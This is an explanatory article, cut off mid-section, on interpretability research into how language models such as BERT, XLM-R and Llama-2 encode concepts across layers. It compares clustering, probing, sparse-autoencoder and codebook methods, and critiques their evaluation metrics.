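# Do language models encode concepts that persist across layers and can explain what the models do?

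## What does it mean to say that a language model encodes a concept?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to sequences of text. Today's chatbots use language models that write by producing one small piece of text after another. Developers design the training procedure, but training produces millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Interpretability is the research field that tries to find out what a model has learned by examining the numbers inside the network.

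Much of that research rests on the assumption that the lists of numbers a model computes while processing a sentence fall into recurring groups, or line up along recurring directions, that correspond to concepts such as "past-tense verb" or "city in Germany". Researchers also assume that they can follow one concept through the successive stages of the computation and use it to explain the output. Saying that a model "encodes" a concept can mean any of these things, and each needs its own evidence.

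### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. The attention block mixes information between tokens: for each token it computes a weighted combination of the vectors at other positions. The feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps as additions. With x(l) for a token's vector after layer l:

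x_mid = x(l−1) + attention output

x(l) = x_mid + feed-forward output

Each layer adds its output to a token's vector, so the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A hidden representation is the value of the sum for one token at one layer. It has 768 entries in the smaller version of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, and can have tens of thousands in large models.

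Information that a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so there is some reason to expect persistence even before measuring it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do cancel information. The individual entries of the stream's vector have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust every weight matrix to match without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for directions and groups of vectors, and seldom ask what a single entry means.

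Much of the early work on concepts used BERT, which differs from today's generative models. BERT is an encoder. It takes in a whole passage at once, with attention running both forwards and backwards, and returns one vector per token. It is trained mainly to fill in hidden words. GPT-type models are decoders, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and a final linear map turns the last layer's vector into scores for the next token. A word's representation in a decoder's late layers therefore has to help predict what comes next, while in BERT it can draw on the words on both sides. Early transformers, including BERT, also rescale the vector after each addition, whereas modern ones rescale only the copy that goes into each block, so the description of the vector as a plain running sum fits modern models better. Because of these differences, a result about BERT's layers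 may not hold for a current model and needs to be tested there.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that meaning might have a geometry predates transformers. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues trained networks that gave each word a single fixed vector. Similar words had nearby vectors, and differences between vectors also carried information. For example, subtracting the vector for "big" from the vector for "biggest" and adding the vector for "small" gave a point whose nearest word was "smallest". On a test of 19,544 such analogies, one of their designs answered 55% of the semantic and 59% of the grammatical questions correctly. They excluded the words in the question when searching for the nearest word, which made the task somewhat easier than the famous examples suggest.

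A fixed vector cannot separate the senses of a word, but BERT's vectors change with context. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a chosen word through BERT and plotted the word's vectors in two dimensions. The vectors for "die" formed three well-separated clusters, one per meaning. They then assigned each new occurrence of a word to the sense whose average vector was closest. This scored 71.1 on a standard measure of accuracy, against 64.8 for always guessing the most common sense, which is a real gain but a smaller one than the plots suggest.

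Research on language models took the term "concept" from computer vision. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wanted to explain an image classifier in terms that people use, such as stripes, rather than pixels. They asked how sensitive the prediction "zebra" is to the presence of stripes. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, credit this line of work for their use of the term.

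Language researchers had another motive, dissatisfaction with probing. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a known label, such as a part of speech, from a model's hidden representations. Researchers used probes to find many categories in those representations, but they had picked every category beforehand. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, objected that this builds human bias into the results and misses any distinction that linguists never drew. For example, the standard tag for numbers treats them all alike, but in BERT's final layer, decimals used as percentages and decimals used as sums of money formed separate clusters.

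### A concept as a group, and as a direction

Dalvi and colleagues define a concept loosely as "a group of words that are meaningful", such as names of ice-hockey teams or words that begin with "anti". They took the hidden representations of many words at one layer, used an algorithm to group nearby ones into clusters, and counted a cluster as a concept if human annotators could say what its members had in common. Sajjad and colleagues dropped that condition and defined an "encoded concept" as the cluster itself. Under this looser definition, a model encodes 1,000 concepts whenever the algorithm is set to produce 1,000 clusters. It is safer to reserve "cluster" for what the algorithm returns and "concept" for the shared property that someone claims the cluster represents.

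Under the rival definition, a concept is a direction in the space of hidden representations. On this view, a hidden representation is partly a sum of vectors along such directions, and how far it extends in the "French" direction indicates how strongly that property is present.

One way to find such an arrow is the concept activation vector of Kim and colleagues. Suppose the concept is "footballer's name". The researcher collects examples of such names and a set of random words, runs both through the model, and records the hidden representations at one chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns a vector v and a number b such that, for a hidden representation a,

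a · v + b > 0 for the examples, and a · v + b ≤ 0 for the random words.

The points where the expression equals zero form a flat boundary between the two sets. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the examples. The classifier seldom separates the sets perfectly. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports a usual accuracy of 80 to 95%. To test whether the direction matters to an output, Kim and colleagues compute how the output's score changes when the representation moves a tiny step along v, and report the share of inputs for which the score rises.

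The method's inventors pointed out that it can produce a meaningless concept activation vector, because a classifier returns some boundary even for a random collection of images. To guard against this, they repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random counterexamples, and keep only concepts whose effect on the output is consistent.

A concept activation vector requires someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden representations from a few active units out of a large set, and the motive for it is a conjecture called superposition. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If a model has more properties than that to represent, it must use directions that overlap, and this works tolerably as long as few properties are present at once.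 An SAE looks for these overlapping directions. In the form that Ferrando and colleagues give, with x for the hidden representation, the encoder is

c = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

and the decoder is

x̂ = W_dec c + b_dec = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c_m f_m + b_dec.

The encoder subtracts a constant vector from x, multiplies the result by a matrix, adds another constant and sets every negative result to zero (that is what ReLU does). This leaves m numbers, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number by a vector of its own and adds everything up to give x̂, an approximation of x. Each of the m units is a latent, the vector fᵢ is the latent's direction, and the full set is the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

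‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + … + |c_m|).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and α sets the balance between them. Because the activity penalty produces the sparsity, a sparse description does not prove that the model's own computation is sparse.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used a simpler sparse autoencoder, in which encoder and decoder share one matrix, on the small model Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M. One latent was active almost only on apostrophes. Subtracting its contribution from the residual stream mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token, as expected for an apostrophe latent. But it was not active on some apostrophes, such as the one in "don't", which had their own latents. The paper also lists the first five latents of a dictionary for an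 early layer, with descriptions written by GPT-4 and a score for how well each description predicted the latent's activity. The highest score was 0.57, while the description "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than chance. A latent, like a cluster, is therefore only a candidate for a concept that the model encodes.

*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) combines groups and directions. It defines a concept as a yes-or-no property of samples and studies the region that samples with the property occupy. It approximates this region by a cone around a central direction, cut off at a smallest and a largest vector length. Across several models, regions fitted to 50 samples of a concept contained about 94% of new samples of it. But samples without the concept can fall in the same region, partly because the fit stretches each cone to include its most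 extreme sample. In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, given equal numbers of samples with and without the concept, those with it made up 79% of the samples inside the region when the concept was a word or a set of related words, and 57% when it was a broader category of meaning. If the region did not discriminate at all, the figure would be 50%.

The word "feature" is best avoided where precision matters, because it has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses: a single neuron, a linear direction, an element of an SAE's dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). Researchers also disagree about how much a feature's label proves. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) assumes that features correspond to concepts and treats finding out which ones as the open problem. *When the Coffee Feature Activates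 on Coffins* (2026) argues that a feature must also work in the model's computation as the concept works for people. The stricter position is sounder, because a description can fit the examples a person looked at and fail on others.

### Three claims that can fail separately

Under either definition, the working assumption of the field contains three claims.

One meaning is that hidden representations at a given layer form groups, or line up along directions, that reflect something the model learned. This claim fails if the grouping comes from the algorithm used to find it, or if people see a theme in unrelated items.

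A further claim is persistence, meaning that the same concepts recur from layer to layer. Each layer could have structure and still share none of it with the next. Finding the same information at many layers also calls for caution, because the residual stream keeps whatever no layer removes. Information may be present at twelve layers because one layer added it and the other eleven did not remove it.

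The last claim is that the concepts explain the model's behaviour. This doesn't follow from persistence, because a concept could persist through the whole network without affecting what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows a correlation between representations and labels, but gives no evidence that the model uses the information. Nicolson and colleagues likewise distinguish whether a concept is represented from whether it is used for the prediction.

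Explanations don't have to depend on groups, either. Within one of the clusters for "die", Coenen and colleagues noticed a gradual scale that followed the number of people dying. If a model relied on such a scale, a direction would describe it well, while dividing it into clusters would add boundaries that aren't in the model.

### Four meanings of "the same concept at two layers"

Persistence is the hardest claim to pin down, because a concept can be "the same" across layers in at least four senses. A line from a football report in Dalvi and colleagues' data helps to distinguish them: "Bookings: Dzagoev, Schennikov, Musa, Akinfeev". In BERT's final layer, the vector for "Musa" fell into a cluster of names that the annotators associated with the Arab region, although the sentence gives no one's origin. They annotated clusters only at that layer, so the examples below of how "Musa" behaves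 at other layers are made up for illustration.

In the weakest sense, a concept persists across two layers if it can be read out from both. For example, one probe may detect that "Musa" is a personal name at layer 2, and another may detect it at layer 11. Each probe learns its own rule, so we learn little from their agreement about how the two layers represent the information. The layer 2 probe might be able to identify the name from its spelling alone.

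A stronger meaning is that the same tokens stay close together from layer to layer. At layer 2 the neighbours of "Musa" might be "Museum" and "Muscat", which share its opening letters, and at layer 11 they might be other players. The name could be readable at both layers even though its neighbours had changed completely. Coenen and colleagues found some evidence that BERT's earlier vectors hold information about meaning that the distances between them don't show. A linear transformation they trained to bring out word senses helped much more at the earlier layers than at the last one.

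A concept's direction and the grouping of words can each change across layers without the other changing. An artificial example has two coordinates, one for "is a name" and one for "is an item in a list". At layer 3 only the name coordinate is in use, so "Musa" and "Ahmed" are both at (1, 0), and "penalties" is at (0, 0). By layer 9 the model has added 3 to the list coordinate of "Musa" and "penalties", which both occur in lists, and nothing to that of "Ahmed", which does not. "Musa" is now at distance 1 from "penalties" and distance 3 from "Ahmed", so a clustering algorithm would put "Musa" with "penalties", even though the direction for names is the same. If the layers in between instead rotated every vector in the same way, the distances and therefore the clusters would stay the same, but the direction that marked names at layer 3 might mark nothing of interest at layer 9.

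In the most demanding sense, a concept persists across layers only if it plays the same causal role at each one. Suppose a generative model has to continue the list of bookings, and the direction for "footballer" is present in the vector for "Musa" at layers 3 and 9. Removing it at layer 3 changes the continuation, but removing it at layer 9 has no effect, because attention has already copied the information to the position where the model predicts the next token. A probe would succeed at both layers and the direction would be the same, but the output depends on it only at layer 3.

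Nicolson and colleagues give this last meaning an exact form. Let f be the part of the network that turns the representation a₁ at an earlier layer into the representation a₂ at a later one. Two concept vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every input,

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂.

Adding v₁ at an early layer must have exactly the same effect as adding v₂ at a later one. A concept can meet this definition even if v₁ and v₂ point in different directions. But the effects must be equal on every input, which is a difficult requirement for a network with nonlinear layers, and concept vectors did not meet it in experiments on image classifiers.

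## How are concepts found by clustering, and what do the clusters contain?

To follow a concept across layers, researchers first need to find candidate concepts at each layer. Clustering finds them by grouping nearby hidden representations, so researchers don't have to name the concepts in advance. Dalvi and colleagues developed this method on BERT, and the later studies described here use the same basic steps but change the models, the labels or the algorithm.

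### From news sentences to 1,000 clusters

Dalvi and colleagues randomly selected 250,000 sentences from 2018 English news, containing about 5 million tokens (here whole words and punctuation marks). To save memory, they removed words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than ten times, and closed-class words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of"). About 210,000 tokens remained, roughly 4% of the sample. This filtering also limited the clusters to uncommon words, many of them names.

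The researchers ran the sentences through BERT-base-cased, the smaller, case-sensitive version of BERT. When BERT split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors to get one vector for the word. Each occurrence of a word kept its own vector, so the same word can fall into several clusters.

They did this for each of BERT's twelve layers and for the embedding layer, the lookup step before the model adds context. They then clustered each layer separately, so the procedure doesn't connect a cluster at layer 5 with a cluster at layer 6.

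The algorithm is agglomerative hierarchical clustering. It starts with each vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters until a chosen number, K, remain. With 210,000 vectors and K = 1,000, this takes about 209,000 merges, and the algorithm never undoes one. The merges form a tree, in which two clusters are siblings if they would merge with each other next.

Ward's criterion decides which pair to merge. For any cluster, one can add up the squared distances of its members from their mean, which measures how spread out the cluster is. A merge increases the total spread, and Ward's criterion picks the pair for which the increase is smallest. For clusters A and B with |A| and |B| members and means m_A and m_B, the increase is

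cost(A, B) = |A||B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖m_A − m_B‖².

Suppose A contains the points (0, 0) and (2, 0), so that its mean is (1, 0), and B contains only (4, 0). The means are 3 apart, so merging A and B increases the spread by (2 × 1)/(2 + 1) × 9 = 6. Calculating the spreads directly gives the same answer. The spread of A is 1 + 1 = 2 and that of B is 0, while the merged cluster has its mean at (2, 0) and a spread of 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. Now add a third cluster, C, with the single point (4, 3), which is also 3 away from B. Merging B and C increases the spread by only (1 × 1)/2 × 9 = 4.5, and merging A and C increases it by 12, so the algorithm joins B and C.

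Each merge increases the total squared distance between vectors and their cluster means. The increase depends on the clusters' sizes as well as the distance between their means, and size matters a lot when clusters are large. Merging two clusters of 100 vectors whose means are 3 apart adds 450. Adding a single vector to a cluster of 100 whose mean is 21 away adds about 437, so the algorithm would do that first. A boundary between two final clusters may therefore reflect how many vectors lie on each side rather than a gap between them.

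Dalvi and colleagues chose K = 1,000 clusters by trial and error after two standard methods for setting K gave unreliable results. They wanted few clusters to have more than 1,000 tokens or fewer than five different words.

### What annotators saw in the clusters

Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the final layer. For each cluster, they saw a word cloud, with more frequent words in larger type, and the sentences the words came from. They judged whether the cluster was meaningful and, if so, gave it one or more labels. If the cluster had a sibling, they also judged whether the two together formed a meaningful group. A consolidation step then settled disagreements.

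They judged 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1%) meaningful. Since the sample was random, the share among all 1,000 clusters at that layer is probably within a few points of this, but we can't infer the share at other layers from this sample. Of 187 sibling pairs, 142 (75.9%) also made sense as one group.

To measure agreement, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

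κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On whether a cluster was meaningful, κ was 0.61. The observed agreement was about 92%, but nearly all answers were "yes", so much of that agreement could be due to chance. The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 79%. Dalvi and colleagues describe 0.61 as substantial, following a common convention. However, they compared each annotator with the consolidated answer, not with the other annotators. The consolidated answer was based on the annotators' own judgements, so agreement between two independent readers was probably lower.

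The annotators produced 174 different labels (an appendix gives 183). Of these, 152 concern meaning, 11 concern spelling or capitals, 10 concern word form, and one concerns position in the sentence. Annotators were instructed to give priority to meaning when they named a cluster, and names of people and places are easy to label by meaning, with labels such as "Germany" or "ice hockey". The counts therefore don't establish that BERT's final layer sorts words mainly by meaning.

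Some clusters draw distinctions that a standard tag set lacks. Percentages and sums of money formed separate clusters, though one more merge would have combined them into a general cluster of decimals. Other clusters contained sea animals, land animals, characters from *Game of Thrones*, or references to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Many clusters fitted several descriptions. One consisted of superlative adjectives ending in "est", and the cluster doesn't show whether spelling or grammar brought the words together.

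The same difficulty affects a cluster that Dalvi and colleagues present as evidence of bias. The cluster contains "Moms", "Mothers", "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". They also cite a sentence about welfare staff whose "good housekeeping" had uncovered an error in disability benefits. The sentence mentions nobody's sex, and they conclude that BERT associates the word with women. Their conclusion is plausible, but "people who look after a home or children" would also describe most of the words in the cluster. Knowing where BERT placed "fathers" or "butler" would help to decide between the two explanations. The example does suggest that the vector for "housekeeping" kept the word's domestic associations in a sentence where it meant careful administration.

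### Matching clusters with linguists' categories

Human annotation is slow, so Dalvi and colleagues also automatically compared all 1,000 final-layer clusters with existing categories. They counted a cluster as aligned with a category if at least 90% of its tokens belonged to it. For example, a cluster of 200 tokens would align with "plural noun" if 184 of them (92%) were plural nouns, but not if only 170 (85%) were.

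| Type of category | Aligned clusters out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 297 |
| Casing, such as an initial capital | 229 |
| Semantic tags, such as "person" or "concrete quantity" | 96 |
| CCG tags (how a word combines grammatically with its neighbours) | 87 |
| Chunks (a word's place in a phrase) | 63 |
| WordNet (a database that sorts words by meaning) | 39 |
| First word of the sentence | 35 |
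| Shared letter sequence | 20 |
| LIWC (psychologists' word lists) | 15 |
| Suffix | 5 |

Part of speech aligned with the most clusters (30%), followed by casing (23%). These categories overlap because a cluster of surnames can align with both "proper noun" and "initial capital". When the researchers merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, the aligned share rose to 50%. Merging tags can't lower the share, since a cluster that is 90% plural nouns is also at least 90% nouns. The extra 20 percentage points come from clusters that mix related tags, such as several verb forms.

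Alignment with a category describes a cluster only weakly, because the category can be far larger than the cluster. The rule requires almost all of the cluster to lie inside the category. A cluster of German place names can align with "proper noun", for example, and hundreds of other clusters might too.

This method also risks some circularity, because the labels for parts of speech, semantic tags, chunks and CCG came from classifiers that the researchers had built on BERT itself. The classifiers are 95 to 97% accurate on standard test data, but their errors may follow BERT's own grouping of words.

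### ConceptX and the seven models

Sajjad and colleagues turned the automatic comparison into a framework, ConceptX, and applied it to seven twelve-layer models: BERT with and without capital letters, the related models RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet, and the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R). They kept K = 1,000 and the 90% threshold but chose words differently, using ten occurrences each of 25,000 words that appeared at least ten times. The overall figure is the share of clusters that align with at least one human category, averaged over the layers.

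| Model | Aligned with any category | The same, with broader tags | Aligned with a part of speech | The same, with broader tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6% | 55.3% | 17% | 39% |
| BERT-cased | 47.2% | 61.5% | 13% | 42% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 62.9% | 18% | 43% |
| BERT-uncased | 50.4% | 63.6% | 16% | 43% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 64.0% | 17% | 42% |
| mBERT | 66.0% | 77.7% | 26% | 53% |
| XLM-R | 72.4% | 81.0% | 24% | 47% |

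Much of the multilingual models' apparent lead in linguistic knowledge comes from spelling, though Sajjad and colleagues suggest that harder training tasks push a model to learn more linguistics. A multilingual model has to cover many languages with one vocabulary, so it cuts English words into smaller pieces, and words that share a piece end up close together. A quarter of XLM-R's clusters aligned with a suffix, compared with 1% of BERT-cased's, and up to 48% aligned with a shared letter sequence of some kind. The multilingual models also have higher figures for parts of speech, so spelling does not account for the whole difference.

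A higher alignment score doesn't mean a model performs better. XLNet has the lowest alignment, yet it outperforms BERT on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests.

The figures also depend on which words are clustered. In ConceptX, 13% of BERT-cased clusters aligned with a part of speech, compared with 30% in the earlier study. For casing, the figures were 7 to 11% across models in ConceptX and 23% in the earlier study. Part of the gap may arise because ConceptX averages over all layers, while the earlier figures describe only the last. Another likely cause is the share of names in each sample. When Sajjad and colleagues repeated their analysis with words that occurred two to ten times, as in the earlier study, they noted that the new sample contained many proper nouns. The trends across layers stayed much the same.

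The alignment rule printed in the ConceptX paper cannot be the one that produced these results. In words, it requires

(number of different words in both the cluster and the category) / J ≥ 0.9,

where J is the number of words in the human category. Under this formula a cluster would align with "noun" only if it contained 90% of all the nouns in the data. The text describes the opposite proportion. An appendix considers a cluster with just two words, "good" and "great", and explains that it would match "adjective" because over 90% of the words in the cluster are adjectives.

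The denominator must be the number of words in the cluster, because merging the part-of-speech tags into broader ones raised BERT-cased's alignment from 13% to 42%. If the denominator were J, the number of words in the category, merging could never raise alignment. A cluster that contained 90% of all verbs would have to contain at least 90% of the words in at least one verb form, so it would have counted as aligned before the merger. (This assumes one tag per word, as the paper's notation does.) *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2024) also uses the cluster's size as the denominator, requiring that the overlap between cluster and category, divided by the size of the cluster, reach the threshold.

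### The clusters that matched nothing

In ConceptX, between 27.6% (XLM-R) and 56.4% (XLNet) of the clusters aligned with no category. Many of these cut across the tag sets. One contained countries and the adjectives derived from them, so it was partly "geopolitical entity" and partly "adjective". Another contained verbs with related meanings in the past tense, the present tense and the "-ing" form. A part-of-speech tagger separates these forms, but the clustering kept them together, apparently because of their meaning. In the earlier BERT study, Dalvi and colleagues also found clusters that people could interpret but that fitted no label, such as one of compound words, and others in which they could see no theme.

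Sajjad and colleagues also tested combinations of part-of-speech tags, counting a cluster as explained if 90% of its words came from two tags, then three, and so on. They report that up to three tags can explain a majority of clusters. Their figures add up to 65% for XLM-R and 60% for mBERT, but only 38% for BERT-cased and for XLNet, so as a share of all clusters, the claim holds only for the multilingual models. Each additional tag also makes a match easier and the description less informative. "Plural noun, adjective or adverb" is harder to recognise as a concept than "past-tense verb".

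### The cost of comparing every pair

Hierarchical clustering needs the distance between every pair of vectors. For 200,000 vectors, that is about 20 billion distances, and storing them alone takes 160 GB at eight bytes each. Dalvi and colleagues report needing about 400 GB in practice. Memory use grows with the square of the number of vectors, so a million vectors would need 25 times as much, or about 10,000 GB. This is why the researchers reduced 5 million tokens to 210,000.

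Hawasly and colleagues tried two algorithms that need less computation. K-Means begins with K provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the centres stop moving. It compares each vector with the centres rather than with other vectors. The Leaders algorithm makes one pass through the data and combines vectors within a set distance of each other. Hierarchical clustering then runs on the averages of these small groups.

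Comparing the algorithms requires some idea of the right answer. Hawasly and colleagues took BERT models that had received further training on one labelling task, such as tagging parts of speech. This training reorganises the upper layers around the task's labels, so a good clustering ought to recover them. The researchers set K to 600 and the alignment threshold to 95%. They also measured coverage, the share of human categories with which at least one cluster aligns. Without it, a method could score well by finding the same few categories again and again. The results for parts of speech at the last layer were:

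| Method | Tokens | Aligned clusters | Categories covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| K-Means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| Leaders, then hierarchical | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% |
| K-Means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% |

K-Means did better than hierarchical clustering even on the same data, and it could also use all of it. It needed about 14 GB of memory and nine hours for the full set, while hierarchical clustering needed 450 GB and nearly fourteen hours for the smaller sample. K-Means did not consistently outperform Leaders, which produced more aligned clusters for CCG tags at layers 10 and 11 and practically matched it on XLM-R.

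K-Means returns a flat list of clusters, so it loses the tree that showed percentages and sums of money belonging together as decimals. It also assigns each word to the cluster with the nearest centre, so it cannot reproduce clusters with irregular shapes. When Dalvi and colleagues assigned new words to their own clusters by finding the nearest cluster mean, the results were inaccurate, which they attributed to the clusters' irregular shapes. A classifier trained on the cluster members worked better, with a precision of 75%. K-Means may have done well in the comparison partly because training on a labelling task gathers each label's words into compact groups, and an ordinary model need not be organised that way. The score used in the comparison also rises when the words in a cluster share a part of speech, but not when the cluster captures a finer distinction, such as German towns.

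The reduced computation made it possible to cluster the representations of Llama-2-7B, a generative model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. At layer 20, 27.5% of the clusters aligned with a part of speech, and the clusters covered 56% of the part-of-speech tags. Hawasly and colleagues then removed words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times, which halved the data. Alignment dropped to 22% and coverage to 29%. They take this as a sign that filtering destroys linguistic structure. But part of the drop probably occurred because tags such as "determiner" apply to only a few very common words, and no cluster can match the tag once the filter has removed them.

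### Replacing the clustering algorithm with a learned codebook

A more recent alternative drops the separate clustering step. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, train a small network with a codebook, a list of 400 learned vectors. An encoder transforms a hidden representation h into a vector z, the method replaces z with the nearest codebook vector e, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from e alone. Training of the encoder and decoder minimises

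‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25 ‖z − e‖²,

where ĥ is the decoder's reconstruction. The first term favours codes that preserve information about h, and the second keeps the encoder's output close to the code it receives. The codebook vectors themselves move towards a running average of the outputs assigned to them. All tokens with the same code then form one candidate concept. A sparse autoencoder describes a token with several latents at once, whereas here each token gets exactly one code, as in clustering.

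The network trains on small batches, so its memory use grows little with the amount of data. With representations from a Qwen model, it used 1.9 GB for 10,000 tokens and 2.5 GB for 500,000. K-Means used 1.8 GB and 17.5 GB for the same amounts, but was slightly faster, taking seven minutes on the largest set while the network took nine. Hierarchical clustering used 229 GB for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger sets.

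Yu and colleagues compared quality on three text-classification tasks with four models (BERT, RoBERTa, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-3B), twelve settings in all. They took the last-layer vector from which the model makes its decision, removed the direction of the concept assigned to it, and measured how much the model's confidence changed. A larger change suggests that the concept matters more to the decision. The codebook method produced the largest change in seven of the twelve settings.

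The codebook method's average lead is small, however. The published figures average to a change of 0.339 for the codebook method, 0.333 for hierarchical clustering and 0.308 for K-Means. Two thirds of the lead over K-Means comes from one setting, BERT on news topics, where K-Means did unusually badly. The clearest gains were on Llama, where the change on toxic comment detection was 0.123, compared with 0.080 for hierarchical clustering and 0.050 for K-Means. The comparison also has a technical weakness. The paper defines the codebook method's concept vectors as averages of encoder outputs, but the test removes them from the original hidden representations. The outputs have the same number of dimensions as those representations, but the encoder has transformed them, so it isn't clear what the removed direction represents.

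Yu and colleagues also asked three language models to rank the methods' concepts by how well they explained 50 predictions in each setting. The codebook method had the best average rank in eight of the twelve settings, hierarchical clustering in three and K-Means in one. For Llama on news topics, where K-Means came first by a wide margin, the three language models' rankings agreed only weakly.

The new method has more settings to tune. Its recommended starting procedure did better than a random codebook in three of the four cases tested, but for Qwen on news topics it gave a change of 0.195, compared with 0.226 for the random codebook. Like K-Means, the method provides no tree of related concepts. Yu and colleagues applied it only to the last layer, so its codes have not yet been compared across layers.

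## Do clusters found at one layer reappear at the next?

A cluster persists if the same tokens group together again at another layer. The clustering methods treat each layer separately, so researchers have to compare the layers afterwards to find out whether clusters persist.

### How the kinds of cluster change with depth

Dalvi and colleagues compared layers indirectly. At each layer of BERT, they counted the clusters that aligned with each type of human category. Sajjad and colleagues did the same for seven models. BERT showed these trends:

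| Type of category | Where aligned clusters are most common in BERT |
|---|---|
| Shared letter sequence | Embedding layer, with a steady fall afterwards |
| WordNet and LIWC word lists | Embedding and lower layers, with a fall after the middle |
| Suffix | Lower-middle layers |
| Part of speech, semantic tags, CCG tags, chunks | Middle and upper layers |
| Casing | Upper layers, after a steady rise |
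| First word of the sentence | Last layers only |

Clusters in early layers mostly group words by shared letter sequences, because words that share a piece start out with similar vectors regardless of meaning. Suffix clusters persist through more layers than clusters based on other letter sequences. Dalvi and colleagues suggest this is because a suffix such as "ful" carries grammatical information, while a sequence such as "ome" does not. But in RoBERTa and XLNet, suffix matches fall steadily with depth, so the explanation doesn't fit every model.

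The contrast between word lists and grammatical tags is partly due to how people define these categories. WordNet and LIWC sort words without looking at the sentence, and the embedding layer has no information about the sentence either. Part-of-speech tags depend on context, since "train" is a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, so clusters can match them better once attention has brought in the surrounding words. Casing also becomes more prominent with depth, even though it is a property of spelling, probably because the clusters that match it are clusters of names, which happen to be capitalized. Sajjad and colleagues found that more than 98% of these clusters consisted of named entities.

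Clusters of sentence-opening words appeared mainly in the last layers. This is more surprising, because BERT adds information about position at the embedding layer, where no such clusters appeared.

Across most of the seven models, matches between clusters and grammatical and semantic tags peaked around layers 8 to 10. The matches then dropped sharply in XLNet and mBERT, while BERT kept more of them to the end. Sajjad and colleagues attribute the drop to the training task, which shapes the last layers most directly. ALBERT varied least from layer to layer, and even its last layers contained clusters of every type. It uses the same weights at all twelve layers, while the other models have separate weights for each. This suggests that the trends in the other models depend on their layers having learned different functions.

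These trends stayed largely the same when Sajjad and colleagues used 600 clusters instead of 1,000. Each published curve is scaled to its own highest point, so a fall by half could mean a drop from 300 clusters to 150 or from 10 to 5. Scaling also hides differences between models. For example, LIWC matches peaked at 186 clusters in uncased BERT and at 65 in mBERT.

### Why the counts cannot follow a cluster

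Two layers can have the same number of clusters that align with a part of speech without having the same clusters. Suppose there are 300 at layer 8 and 300 at layer 9. These could be the same 300 groups of tokens. But the noun clusters at layer 8 might divide nouns by topic, while those at layer 9 divide them by their role in the sentence, so that hardly any cluster at one layer resembles a cluster at the other.

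The number of aligned clusters can also change even when the clusters barely change. For example, a cluster of 200 tokens that includes 180 plural nouns just meets the 90% threshold for alignment. If it keeps all 200 tokens at the next layer and gains one verb, the share of plural nouns falls to 180 out of 201, or 89.6%, and the cluster no longer counts as aligned.

The layer-wise results therefore support the claim that the content of clusters changes with depth, but they don't show whether individual clusters persist. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that the early groups "evolve into linguistic manifolds" as context comes in, which implies that the same groups persist and change. But the paper's counts can't distinguish a group that gradually changes from a new one that replaces it.

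Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that they use human categories as a proxy. They write that a proper comparison would require people to annotate the clusters at every layer, which is expensive. Annotation is needed to find out what each cluster means, but not whether its members stay together. The researchers had clustered the same tokens at every layer, so they could have counted how many tokens each pair of clusters from different layers shared. Neither paper includes this comparison, even in its appendices.

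### Matching clusters by the tokens they share

A direct test takes a cluster A at one layer and a cluster B at another and measures their Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

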